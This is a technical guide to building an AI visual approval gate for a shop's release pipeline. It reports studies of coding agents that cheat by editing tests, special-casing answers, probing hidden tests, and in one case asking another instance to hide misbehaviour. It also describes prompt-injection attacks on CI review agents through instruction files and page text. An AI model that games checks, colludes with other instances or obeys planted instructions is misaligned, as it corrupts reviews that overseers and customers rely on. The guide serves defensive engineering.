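Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that agents can pass only by cheating. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, while in the "conflicting" version, the tests require different results for the same input. The agents could edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave them alone and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

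On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. On the conflicting project tasks, more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a wider range of ways, including writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

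Newer models still do this, though their rates vary widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study from a small laboratory, used the short puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%, and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. The agents were free to edit the tests, but all of the cheats were special cases in the solution, so write-protecting the tests would have stopped none of them.

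These rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't predict how often an agent would cheat on an ordinary change. But a visual gate creates the same situation whenever a baseline is out of date or a screenshot is unstable. A correct page then fails, and the author can pass only by making the page worse or changing the gate.

Agents also tamper with tests on tasks that do have solutions. Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used software to review an internal model's training runs on tasks from real pull requests. The model tampered with the tests' source of correct answers in 3.69% of runs and with the software that runs the tests in 8.25%. In 30% of runs, it fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see. The 3.69% figure is the closest match to an agent replacing a baseline screenshot, because the baseline is also a test's source of correct answers.

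Runs with either kind of tampering succeeded less often (47% and 41%) than the average run (60%). That may be because agents tamper when they are already struggling. A gate should therefore check a change to a test or baseline more closely when it follows several failed attempts to fix the page.

METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, found in June that cheating had made one of its results unusable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time.

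METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its early submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, but didn't publish the rate. The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs:

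| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks may have affected the amount of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result. The main lesson for an approval gate is that hiding the tests isn't enough if the coding agent can find them or learn about them through repeated attempts.

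### What reduces the cheating

Simple instructions can reduce cheating considerably. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks under the original instructions. It cheated on 8 when the instructions included a warning that an AI reviewer would read the session, and on 1 when they instead included a sentence forbidding special cases for tests. It still solved as many ordinary tasks as before. Stricter instructions had less effect on the project tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where they reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting versions only from 66% to 54%.

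Letting agents end a task by asking for human intervention had a larger effect for some models. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this option reduced cheating on the conflicting project tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. In the shop, a coding agent should be able to report that a baseline looks wrong, which sends the change to a person without counting as a failure.

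Asking the agent what it did also takes little effort. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models' reports included the special case in all 55 of the cheats studied. Without that request, output from Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their cheats. A team can require every coding agent to list the tests, baselines and settings it changed, but should compare the list with the actual changes, since a later model's list may leave more out.

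Automatic detection has worked well on short programs and poorly on larger ones. A model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats in Ghosh's study. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86–89% of cheats on the short puzzles, but only 42–65% on the project tasks. In one missed case, the judge accepted the agent's explanation that its cheat was a way to support older software. A visual gate could accept a similar excuse, such as a claim that the order total had moved as part of a new mobile design.

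### Whether a second reviewer is independent

A second reviewer takes the decision away from the author, but it only reduces errors if it catches some of what the first reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra share due to common weaknesses. For p = 10%, the formula gives:

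| Correlation ρ | Defects that both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A team that assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.5 would therefore expect less than a fifth of the escapes it would get.

To estimate ρ, the team can run both reviewers on the same planted defects. If their miss rates a and b differ, the formula for the chance that both miss a defect becomes ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). In the study of real code bugs cited earlier for human catch rates, the best agent missed 28.1%, the people missed 50%, and both missed 17.9%. That gives a correlation of about 0.17, which is encouraging for pairing an agent with a person, although the researchers chose the bugs so that people caught exactly half.

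The evidence on pairs of models is less reassuring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (guessing would give 33%) and 42% of the time on another (guessing would give 13%). These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so two leading models may make more of the same mistakes than one would expect from their different names.

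Pairs of models differ widely in how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where at least one model in a pair answered a difficult science question wrongly. Both models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of these cases for one pair and in 2.1% for another. A team therefore has to measure shared errors in the pair it intends to use.

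Song's experiment is more like an approval gate because the models had to find errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better model rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

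Xiang and colleagues also found that review by a different model can make solutions worse. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the review repaired 3 solutions and broke 13. A QA agent that only gives a verdict cannot break a page this way, but the same mistaken objections would lead it to block working changes.

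Another reason to avoid a reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent is that it may favour the agent's work. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which models favoured their own output and that of similar systems. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. Two copies of one model might also cooperate. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A coding agent should have no private channel to the QA agent, and the QA agent should treat the pull request's description as a claim to check.

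### When people copy the agent's verdict

People may also accept an automated verdict without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. To estimate the effect with the formula, suppose a person copies the QA agent's verdict in a share d of cases and judges independently in the rest, with the same miss rate as the agent. Then ρ equals d. If each finds 90% of defects when working alone, but the person copies half of the agent's verdicts, together they miss 5.5% of defects, compared with 1% if the person always judged independently.

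BrowserStack's plugin may encourage reviewers to copy its verdict, because it classifies a build as clean before asking them to approve it. A safer screen would show the change's stated purpose and the pictures first, and reveal the agent's verdict only after the reviewer had recorded their own. This takes longer, so the shop might use it only for approval tiers where a person must decide.

The team can also measure how often its reviewers copy the agent's verdict. It puts planted defects that the agent wrongly passed into a test queue for people to review, and shows the verdict on half of them. If people catch 80% of the defects when the verdict is hidden and 60% when it is visible, then d is about 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A high d would mean that human approval is worth less than the team assumed when it compared the cost of a review with the losses it prevents.

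### Rules that separate the author from the gate

The QA agent needs its own account, and the coding agent must never hold that account's token. According to *ADR 3* (2023), a decision record from the British government's website GOV.UK, a dedicated machine user approves and merges certain automated pull requests, so the approvals don't carry a developer's name. That user's token can also change code in all of the organisation's repositories. A QA agent that only reports a verdict doesn't need that permission and shouldn't have it.

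Account rules alone cannot ensure that a person approves a change. The documentation for Arlyn, a small software project, recommends GitHub settings under which an agent can open pull requests but only a human with write access can approve and merge them. But GitHub checks the account, so an agent using that person's token would meet the same requirement. On a developer's computer, the coding agent should therefore run without access to the credentials the developer uses to approve changes.

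For the shop, the permissions might look like this:

| Account | Code | Verdict | Baselines, tests and gate settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes on its own branch | None | Proposes changes |
| Person who commissioned the change | Writes on the branch | None on this change | Proposes changes |
| QA agent | Reads | Passes, blocks or escalates | Reads |
| Named owner of the gate | Writes, like any developer | Decides escalated changes by other people | Approves changes that other people propose |

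Each gate setting, including the tolerances, the ignored regions and the QA agent's instructions, needs a named owner. The pipeline should load these settings from the main branch, so that a pull request cannot relax the rules it is checked against. Any settings in a vendor's dashboard need the same restriction. A sole developer can at least ask someone outside the project to approve changes to the gate.

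Fixed checks should finish before any AI reviewer starts. UiPath, which sells automation software, has a *CI/CD recipe* that runs the build as an ordinary step and evaluates the agent's verdict separately, so no review can turn a failed build into a success. The shop can run its screenshot comparison and its count of captured screens the same way.

When a pull request changes a test or baseline, the gate should first check the new page against the old version of that test or baseline. *ImpossibleBench* did something similar when it made the tests read-only and, before scoring, restored any that an agent had changed. The gate should then show the owner the old and new baselines together, or the old and new tolerance in pixels. A summary such as "Two baselines replaced, one ignored region 60 pixels taller" is much harder to overlook than a list of changed file names. Write protection doesn't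 stop the coding agent from adding special cases to the page itself, so the shop should also run some checks with customers and baskets that the agent has never seen.

Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that the author didn't prepare. The QA agent should open the preview and take its own screenshots, since the coding agent's screenshots show only what it chose to capture. It should also learn the purpose of the change from the original request. Withholding the purpose is a poor alternative. In Song's experiment, weaker models scored two or three points higher when they reviewed without the requirements, but strong models scored no higher. In CATTest, Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse without the feature document. Suppose the shop's product manager had asked that "customers can enter a code and see the new total before they pay", and the coding agent had shortened this to "Add a discount-code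 field to the checkout page". The faulty page satisfies the shortened version, but the QA agent would have known from the original to look for the total.

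## Protecting the verdict from outside content, stolen credentials and build changes

Separate accounts stop an author from approving a change directly, but the author still writes most of what the QA agent reads. Any of that material can carry an indirect prompt injection. The attack works because the model receives the agent's real instructions together with the material it has to judge, and current models can't reliably tell them apart.

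### What the agent reads and what it holds

| What the agent reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Page text, images and the accessibility tree | The author; customers, through names and reviews |
| The pull request's title, description and comments | The author; on a public project, anyone with an account |
| Instruction files for AI agents in the repository | The author, if the pipeline loads them from the branch under review |
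| Advertisements, maps and other embedded content | Outside companies |
| Build logs and error messages | The author, through the code that produces them |

The shop's fixed test data already keeps real customers' text away from the agent, and replacing each advertisement with a fixed picture would remove another source of outside content. The author's text has to stay, because the gate exists to judge it.

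The agent may also hold a key for the AI model, a token for the repository and the login of a test customer. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A gate agent with no secrets and no network access can still do harm by passing a faulty page, because its approval allows the merge.

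### Why an error rate says little about a deliberate fault

The 6.3% false-pass rate used in the earlier calculations is for bugs that a coding agent introduced by accident. Someone who wants a fault released can look for one that the model overlooks, or write text that leads the model to excuse it, and can test versions privately on the same model. If they find one that works, the false-pass rate for that change is close to 100%, whatever the average is.

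Repeated runs offer little protection, because a steered agent may make the same mistake every time. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack on GitHub five times against each model they tried it on, and for any given model the attack either worked all five times or failed all five times. With only five runs, an attack that always failed could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

### Evidence from code and issue agents

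The public evidence comes from agents that review code or sort bug reports (called issues on GitHub), not from visual gates.

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks in live pipelines with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. All the setups tested let an outsider's contribution start the agent without approval, and in them every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The most damaging attacks used instruction files inside the unmerged contribution, which the agent's software loaded as if the project's owner had written them. Seven of the nine models compared followed such files, but six of the nine resisted every attempt to instruct them through the text of a pull request or issue. In one case, a reviewer that had caught a security flaw in an ordinary run missed it after an attack.

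A newer model may help, but a team can't count on it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files that older models from the same companies had followed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, did not resist them.

In February 2026, someone used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The version stayed up for about eight hours and installed another, harmless program on users' machines, according to the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

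Two months earlier, Cline had set up an AI agent to sort issues from any GitHub user and had given it a shell, which let it run any command. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The agent couldn't change Cline's code, but its job shared a file cache with the job that published releases. Rizwan says an attacker could have used that cache to reach the publishing credentials, but doesn't establish how the intruder got the token.

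A researcher had reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline responded only when he published it on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong token, so the exposed one kept working for another eight days.

### How much simple defences help

Isbarov and colleagues repeated nine of the attacks with different defences in place. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to see what drawbacks each defence had.

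| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on disk after downloading the code | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, especially the shell | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, the format of the tested instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown restrictions together | 2 | 4 |
| Review only changes by trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
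| All of these restrictions | 0 | 3 |
| Remove the agent's power to merge | 9 | 4 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line of configuration and cost nothing in these tests, so every team should do it.

The zero for trusted authors overstates the protection, because all nine attacks came from outsiders and the defence works by refusing to review outsiders' changes. A company that accepts changes only from employees already has this defence, but its coding agents read web pages, bug reports and other people's packages, and may copy text from them into a change.

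Removing the agent's power to merge stopped it from merging a bad change by itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, including four that corrupted the review. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that removing this power doesn't restore the integrity of a review. At a visual gate, a person would still receive a corrupted recommendation, and people who tend to copy the agent's verdict would repeat it.

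### Loading instructions from the main branch

On GitHub, the event that starts a workflow (the file that lists a pipeline's steps) determines whose version of that file runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the two main choices.

The `pull_request` event uses the workflow file from the proposed merge, which an outsider may have edited. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds other secrets. The `pull_request_target` event uses the file from the main branch and can give the run secrets and a token with write access. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), since December 2025 this event has used the main branch's file even if the pull request targets another branch. An author therefore can't bring back an old, weaker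 version of the workflow by choosing a different target.

This protects the pipeline's steps, but not necessarily the agent's instructions. If the agent starts in a folder that holds the author's code, its software may still load an instruction file from there. Removing Markdown files blocks the instruction files that Isbarov and colleagues tested, but they note that some tools also load commands or custom tools from other file types, and that each new release can add more. Removing Markdown files also hides documentation that a reviewer might need.

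A visual gate can avoid most of this, because its agent doesn't have to work inside the author's code. The shop can start the agent in an empty folder, give it instructions from the main branch, and supply the screenshots, diffs and code changes as data. The agent then doesn't load any file in the change as instructions. It still reads whatever the author puts on the page, including words inside a picture, which a text filter won't remove. *GitInject* did not test pictures, so its results don't show how often an attack through a picture would work.

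### Building outside code without secrets

A code review tool can treat a change as text, but a visual gate has to run it. Installing the packages and building the page can both execute commands written by the change's author, so the team should build the preview in a job with no access to secrets.

The screenshots need to be taken on a separate machine, because the author's code could alter pictures taken on the machine where it runs. The second machine opens the preview in a browser, as a customer would. This doesn't reveal whether the page behaves differently for the gate than for customers, which is one reason for the unseen baskets and customers recommended earlier. Any files from the build job should also be treated as untrusted, as GitHub's guide advises for workflows that receive files from an earlier run.

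GitHub has also made the most common mistake harder to make. In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard step that downloads code so that it refuses to fetch a fork's pull request into a run with elevated privileges. It planned to add this check to older supported versions in July, though teams that had pinned an exact version would have to upgrade themselves. The check doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads by other means, or runs that start from a comment, and a team can switch it off. GitHub also plans to block `pull_request_target` from 2 December 2026 in public, but not private, repositories that haven't set their own policy.

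The download rule applies to forks, but the shop's coding agent works on a branch in the shop's own repository, so the shop has to separate the build from the secrets itself.

Shared caches need the same care. By default, `pull_request_target` runs can read the main branch's cache but can't write to it. New issues triggered Cline's agent, so this rule alone might not have covered it. Cline now follows a broader, simpler rule and doesn't use caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

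### Having a separate program post the verdict

The QA agent doesn't need permission to post its own verdict, because a separate job can post it. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents in pipelines, works this way and has been in public preview since June (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent will try to misuse anything it can reach. The agent can read the repository but can only request changes to it. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks whether the workflow allows each request, limits the number of requests and removes unwanted content such as links. A different job then carries out the remaining requests.

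GitHub claims in its documentation that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository under this design. But a compromised agent acting as a gate can still issue a false pass, which lets someone else merge a faulty change.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains how a team can bar the agent from submitting approving reviews, and recommends allowing only comments by default. But an agent that can create status checks can still choose among seven results, three of which allow a merge.

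The shop can keep that choice away from the agent. The agent returns a list that marks each changed screenshot as intended, unclear or defective, and the shop's own program works out the verdict from the rules described earlier. The program refuses to post a pass if:

- the commit in the list is not the one the pipeline built
- fewer than 360 screenshots exist
- a changed screenshot has no judgement, or has one outside the permitted three

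This stops a steered agent from skipping screens or posting a pass on someone else's pull request, but the agent can still mark a defective screen as intended. For the faults that matter most, the program can also require fixed tests, such as one that fails when another element covers the order total. Persuasive text can't change the result of these tests, but the author could still write a page that behaves differently when tested.

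*Threat Detection* describes how GitHub uses AI to check the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything is posted. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may share weaknesses, but a team can choose another engine or add ordinary scanning tools. The check is probably better at finding a leaked password than a false pass, because a statement like "The new discount field matches the request" looks harmless whether or not it is true.

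### Limiting credentials and network access

In GitHub's design, a separate program holds the key for the AI model and passes the agent's requests to the model, so the agent has no key to reveal. The shop can protect verdicts the same way by giving its posting program, not the agent, a short-lived token that can only write status checks.

Anthropic's course page *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and no standing production credentials. In its example, development, staging and production each have their own server and token, and the staging job receives only the staging token. A stolen token therefore works only briefly and in one environment, but someone who controls the job while it runs can still use the token.

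Cline has since replaced its stored publishing tokens with a method called OIDC, in which the release job proves its identity each time it publishes. When cancelling credentials in February, its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked. Rizwan writes that they now test the credential itself.

Network limits reduce both what reaches the agent and what it can send out. GitHub's design puts the agent behind a firewall that allows only listed destinations. The shop's agent needs access only to the preview and perhaps a test payment service, so the firewall can block everything else, including advertising networks.

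Data can still leave through the permitted routes, however. The preview runs the author's code, which receives anything the agent types into a form, so the preview should contain only invented data and have its own network limits. Data can also leave in the posted verdict. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the vendor Aident, describes a demonstration that the security company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In it, a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. A QA agent should be able to read only the project it is checking, and screenshots attached in a public project shouldn't contain private information.

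### Blocking when the agent fails or times out

A gate fails closed if it treats a missing answer as a refusal. GitHub's threat detection works this way, so if the detection job crashes, the workflow posts nothing. Production releases in Anthropic's example also fail closed, because the release command isn't on the agent's list of permitted tools and only a small approval program that runs beforehand can allow it. If that program fails to run, the release doesn't happen.

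GitHub counts a skipped job as a success, so the shop's posting program must not be a job that the pipeline can skip. It should run whatever happened to the jobs before it, and post a failure if no complete list arrives within, say, 30 minutes. If the program never starts, the required check stays pending and blocks the merge.

Failing closed also lets outsiders delay releases. Isbarov and colleagues found that a single pull request written to keep the agent busy could cost the project's owner $1.11, and they projected up to $111 for a hundred such requests. Those sums are small, but a team that has used up its model budget can't pass anyone's changes. Limiting submission size and the number of runs per author would contain this problem.

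The agent will also have outages, and a team in a hurry may respond by making the check optional. The team should decide in advance who can approve a change while the agent is unavailable. The record of any such approval should show that a person made it without a verdict from the agent.

### Tying the verdict to one build

These measures protect how the agent reaches its verdict, but somebody could still apply a sound verdict to different files. To prevent this, the record needs to include the commit and a digest of the release files, which is a short value calculated from their contents. In practice, any change to the files produces a different digest.

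The digest has to cover everything the team releases. Comparing only the main program would not have revealed the tampering in Cline's unauthorised version, because that program had the same digest as in the previous release. The intruder had changed only the package's settings file, adding an installation script and a new version number.

The commit alone isn't enough either, because the same commit can produce different pages. For a pull request, GitHub's download step normally fetches the author's branch merged with the main code, so the page can change after someone else's work reaches the main branch. It can also change after an update to a package it depends on. GitHub's settings for cancelling old approvals also apply if the merge base, the last commit the two branches share, brings in new changes after the review.

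The safest approach is to build once and release the same files the gate checked. The deployment program looks up their digest and stops unless the gate recorded a pass for it. Settings that differ between the preview and production, such as database addresses, must come from outside the files. If the hosting company rebuilds a preview for production, as Vercel does, the team should run the gate again on the production build before customers reach it.

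A signature lets the deployment program check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The open standard in-toto defines a format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies files by their digests and describes something about them, such as the tests they passed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another open standard, sets requirements for the record of how software was built. At its third build level, the build steps can't reach the key that signs that record.

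The shop could issue two statements about the same digest. The build service would sign one that names the commit, and the posting program would sign the other, which gives the verdict and the version of the gate's rules. The deployment program would require both.

Cline now publishes a signed record that links each version to a commit and a workflow run. Anyone who checks this record can detect a package published outside the normal process. The record offers less protection against an intruder who controls the release job, because that job would sign the altered files as usual. A signed verdict has a similar limit, because its signature is still valid when the author has persuaded the agent to pass a faulty page.

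### A change edited after approval

Suppose the author of the discount-code change has moved the account banner so that guests on phones can see the order total again. The new version passes, and then the author edits it. The times, commits and digests in the table are invented, and real identifiers are much longer.

| Time | Event | Commit | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The pipeline builds the repaired checkout | 7d2e | a91f | The gate starts |
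| 14:12 | The agent marks every change as intended | 7d2e | a91f | The program signs and posts a pass |
| 14:20 | A person approves the change | 7d2e | a91f | GitHub allows the merge |
| 14:25 | The author pushes "Fix typo in banner", which also makes the banner taller | 3b8c | None yet | GitHub cancels the person's approval and waits for a new pass |
| 14:37 | The gate checks the new build | 3b8c | c40d | The banner covers the total again, so the program posts a block |

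Nobody had to suspect the author or notice the edit. Without the setting that cancels old approvals, the agent would still have checked the new commit, but the person's approval would have carried over to a page they had never seen.

If the author instead pushes at 14:11, a minute before the verdict, the result depends on a setting in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. When a team sets the check's target to "triggering", the software looks up the pull request's newest commit when it posts the result, so the pass that the agent gave to 7d2e would appear on 3b8c. GitHub does this on purpose, so that the check always refers to the latest version. That suits a report that people only read, but it is dangerous in a gate. If the team leaves the setting out, the pass stays with the commit that started the run.

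Suppose the author never makes the edit, and the team merges 7d2e. Before the release, someone with access to the stored files replaces one of them. The commit is still the approved one, so checking only the commit would let the release continue. The deployment program calculates a new digest, finds no signed pass for it and stops. It should also stop if another change has reached the main branch in the meantime, because a91f would then be out of date and the gate would need to judge a new build.

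If the banner's text comes from a database, the shop's marketing staff could cause the same fault without changing any of these files. A longer sentence could make the banner cover the total on the live page, and every digest would still match. To prevent this, the shop would have to send text edits through the gate too, or change the layout so that the banner can't cover the total however long its text is.

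## What a wrong approval lets into production

The damage from a wrong approval depends partly on whether a screenshot could have revealed the fault. If it could, the team can add a missing screenshot or improve the agent. If not, the team needs another kind of check, because a better model looking at the same screenshots would still miss the fault. Some harmful changes also bypass the pipeline and reach customers without passing through any approval gate.

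### Faults a screenshot could show

If the order total stays hidden, some guests will abandon the purchase, and others will pay and later dispute the charge. If the banner covered the payment button instead, no guest could pay on a phone, and the shop would probably notice the fall in sales within hours. Faults that affect fewer people can last much longer. Suppose a layout breaks only in German on tablets, and 1% of customers use that combination. Even if all of them leave, sales fall by about 1%, which the shop could mistake for a slow week.

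Each of these faults shows up only under certain conditions, and the pipeline has to reproduce them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Visible fault | What the customer experiences | Screenshot that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden total | Guests pay without seeing the price | Guest checkout at phone width |
| Unusable button | The payment button stays grey after the customer fills in the form | The completed form, as well as the empty one |
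| Layout broken in one language | A long German label runs outside the order button | The same screen in every language the shop uses |
| Layout broken at one width | Two columns overlap on a small tablet | A width between phone and tablet |
| Misleading subscription screen | "Free trial" is in large letters, and the monthly price is in small pale text | The whole screen at normal size |

Misleading screens are the hardest for an agent to catch because nothing on them looks broken. Suppose a pull request titled "Improve newsletter sign-up" makes the consent box ticked by default. The layout is tidy and the change matches its description, so an agent that checks the page for bugs and against the author's intent could reasonably approve it. The agent needs a rule that doesn't depend on the author's intent, such as "no box that costs money or shares data may start ticked".

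A single screenshot also can't show whether refusing is harder than accepting. A customer might subscribe with one click but have to go through five screens to cancel. The agent has to try both and count the steps. A person should still decide whether the result is fair, so consent boxes belong in the tier that always needs a named reviewer.

### Faults that leave the picture unchanged

A page can look right and still send data to the wrong place, charge the wrong price or exclude people who can't use a mouse. The table pairs each of these faults with a check that covers it.

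| Invisible fault | Example in the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered script | A visitor-counting script starts copying card numbers | Script inventory, integrity hashes, content security policy |
| Wrong form destination | The address form sends its data to an old test server | A test of where the data goes |
| Excess server calls | The basket page requests the stock level 50 times | A limit on requests per page |
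| Wrong charge | The page shows the discount, but the server charges the full price | A price check on the server |
| Lost keyboard or screen-reader access | The Tab key never reaches the discount field | Automated accessibility tests and a person's own trial |
| Behaviour for some users only | A script changes the page for one customer | Comparison of served files with released files; a test of each planned version |

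An agent can't see these faults in a picture, but it could find some of them with other evidence. For example, a record of the browser's network requests would show the 50 requests for the stock level. The team has to give the agent that record and tell it how many requests are too many.

There seems to be no public account of an AI visual gate approving a harmful release, though a systematic search might find one. The lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such gates are new and a company that explains a fault doesn't always list the checks that the fault passed. The three documented cases below did not involve an AI visual gate, as far as their published accounts show, but they illustrate what such a gate would have examined.

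### Cloudflare's repeated requests

Cloudflare, whose network protects websites and delivers their content, lets customers change their settings in a web dashboard. On 12 September 2025, a new version of the dashboard helped overload one of the company's own services.

The dashboard uses React, a software library for building interfaces. React can rerun a piece of code whenever something on a given list changes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its developers included in such a list an object that the page recreated at every update. React treated the object as new each time and reran the code, so the dashboard sent the same request to the server many times while drawing one page, when it should have sent it once.

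The new version went out at 16:32 UTC, and nothing failed for 85 minutes. At 17:50, Cloudflare released an update to its Tenant Service, which helps decide whether a customer's request is authorised. The service became overloaded seven minutes later. Without it, Cloudflare's other programs couldn't authorise requests and returned errors. An attempted repair at 18:58 made things worse. The dashboard was fully available again at 19:12. Websites on Cloudflare's network kept working throughout.

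The dashboard would very probably have looked normal to a visual gate, since Cloudflare reports no display fault. An agent clicking through a preview would also have found the dashboard working, because one visitor's extra requests don't overload a service. But the change was an ordinary release, so a different check in the pipeline could have stopped it.

A test can catch needless requests by opening the page, waiting for it to finish loading and counting the requests to each address. If the dashboard should load a customer's organisations only once, the test fails when there is a second request. A time limit would be less reliable, because a fast test server can answer dozens of needless requests without a noticeable delay.

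The team should repeat the test with the server returning errors. Cloudflare's faulty version also retried failed requests, which added load when the service was least able to handle it. When the service recovered, every open dashboard tried to reconnect at once. Cloudflare planned to add random delays to spread out these attempts, and to label each request as new or a retry because its engineers had struggled to tell them apart. A test can use the same label to check that the page waits longer after each failure and eventually stops retrying.

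Counting requests would have removed only one of several causes. Cloudflare calls the dashboard fault the immediate trigger, but also blames a simultaneous service update and a lack of spare capacity.

### British Airways' payment page

In the summer of 2018, an attacker copied card details from customers who were booking flights on the British Airways website. Two years later, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the airline £20 million, though British Airways did not admit liability.

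According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the attacker entered the airline's network on 22 June using a cargo contractor employee's login. The account did not require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker then found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file and eventually edited a script on the public website.

For 15 days from 21 August, the page sent a copy of each customer's card details to BAways.com, a site the attacker controlled. Bookings and payments continued as usual. British Airways learned of the problem from a third party on 5 September and contained it within 90 minutes. The whole attack may have exposed personal data of about 429,612 people.

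The attacker edited the airline's website without going through its approval process, so a visual gate in that process would not have checked the change. Even if it had, the payment page would have looked ordinary. Employees needed formal approval to change the website's code, but the airline identified no measure that would have detected an unapproved change. The regulator believed the airline should have monitored its files for such changes.

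The *Penalty Notice* also describes a fault that did go through the release process. In December 2015, the airline put a system into service with a testing feature still switched on. The feature wrote customers' card details, in most cases including the security code, to log files without encryption. The system deleted each log after 95 days, but in July 2018 the remaining logs held the details of about 108,000 cards, which the attacker could read.

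People had reviewed some of the code before release. The ICO found that their reviews seemed to be enough to confirm that the code worked as intended, but not to control what it wrote to the logs. A visual gate has a similar weakness if it checks only whether the promised feature appears and works.

A team can test for this fault by placing an order with a recognisable fake card number, then searching the logs for it. The search has to include the live system's logs, because a testing feature may be on in a preview for good reason, and finding the number there is little evidence that the feature was left on in production.

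### The altered wallet interface behind the Bybit theft

Safe{Wallet} is a web interface for cryptocurrency wallets that need several people to approve each payment. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, used it for a wallet that needed at least three approvals. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from that wallet, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

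The thieves had altered a script in the interface. The script worked normally unless someone approved a payment from one particular Bybit wallet. It then replaced the payment with an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. After each signature, it put the original details back.

Rivas and colleagues infer that Bybit's staff saw the transfer they intended to make. The devices they used to confirm it may have displayed the real instruction, but as long codes that are easy to confuse. One field showed an unusual type of operation, but this could have looked familiar because Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of the same type in January.

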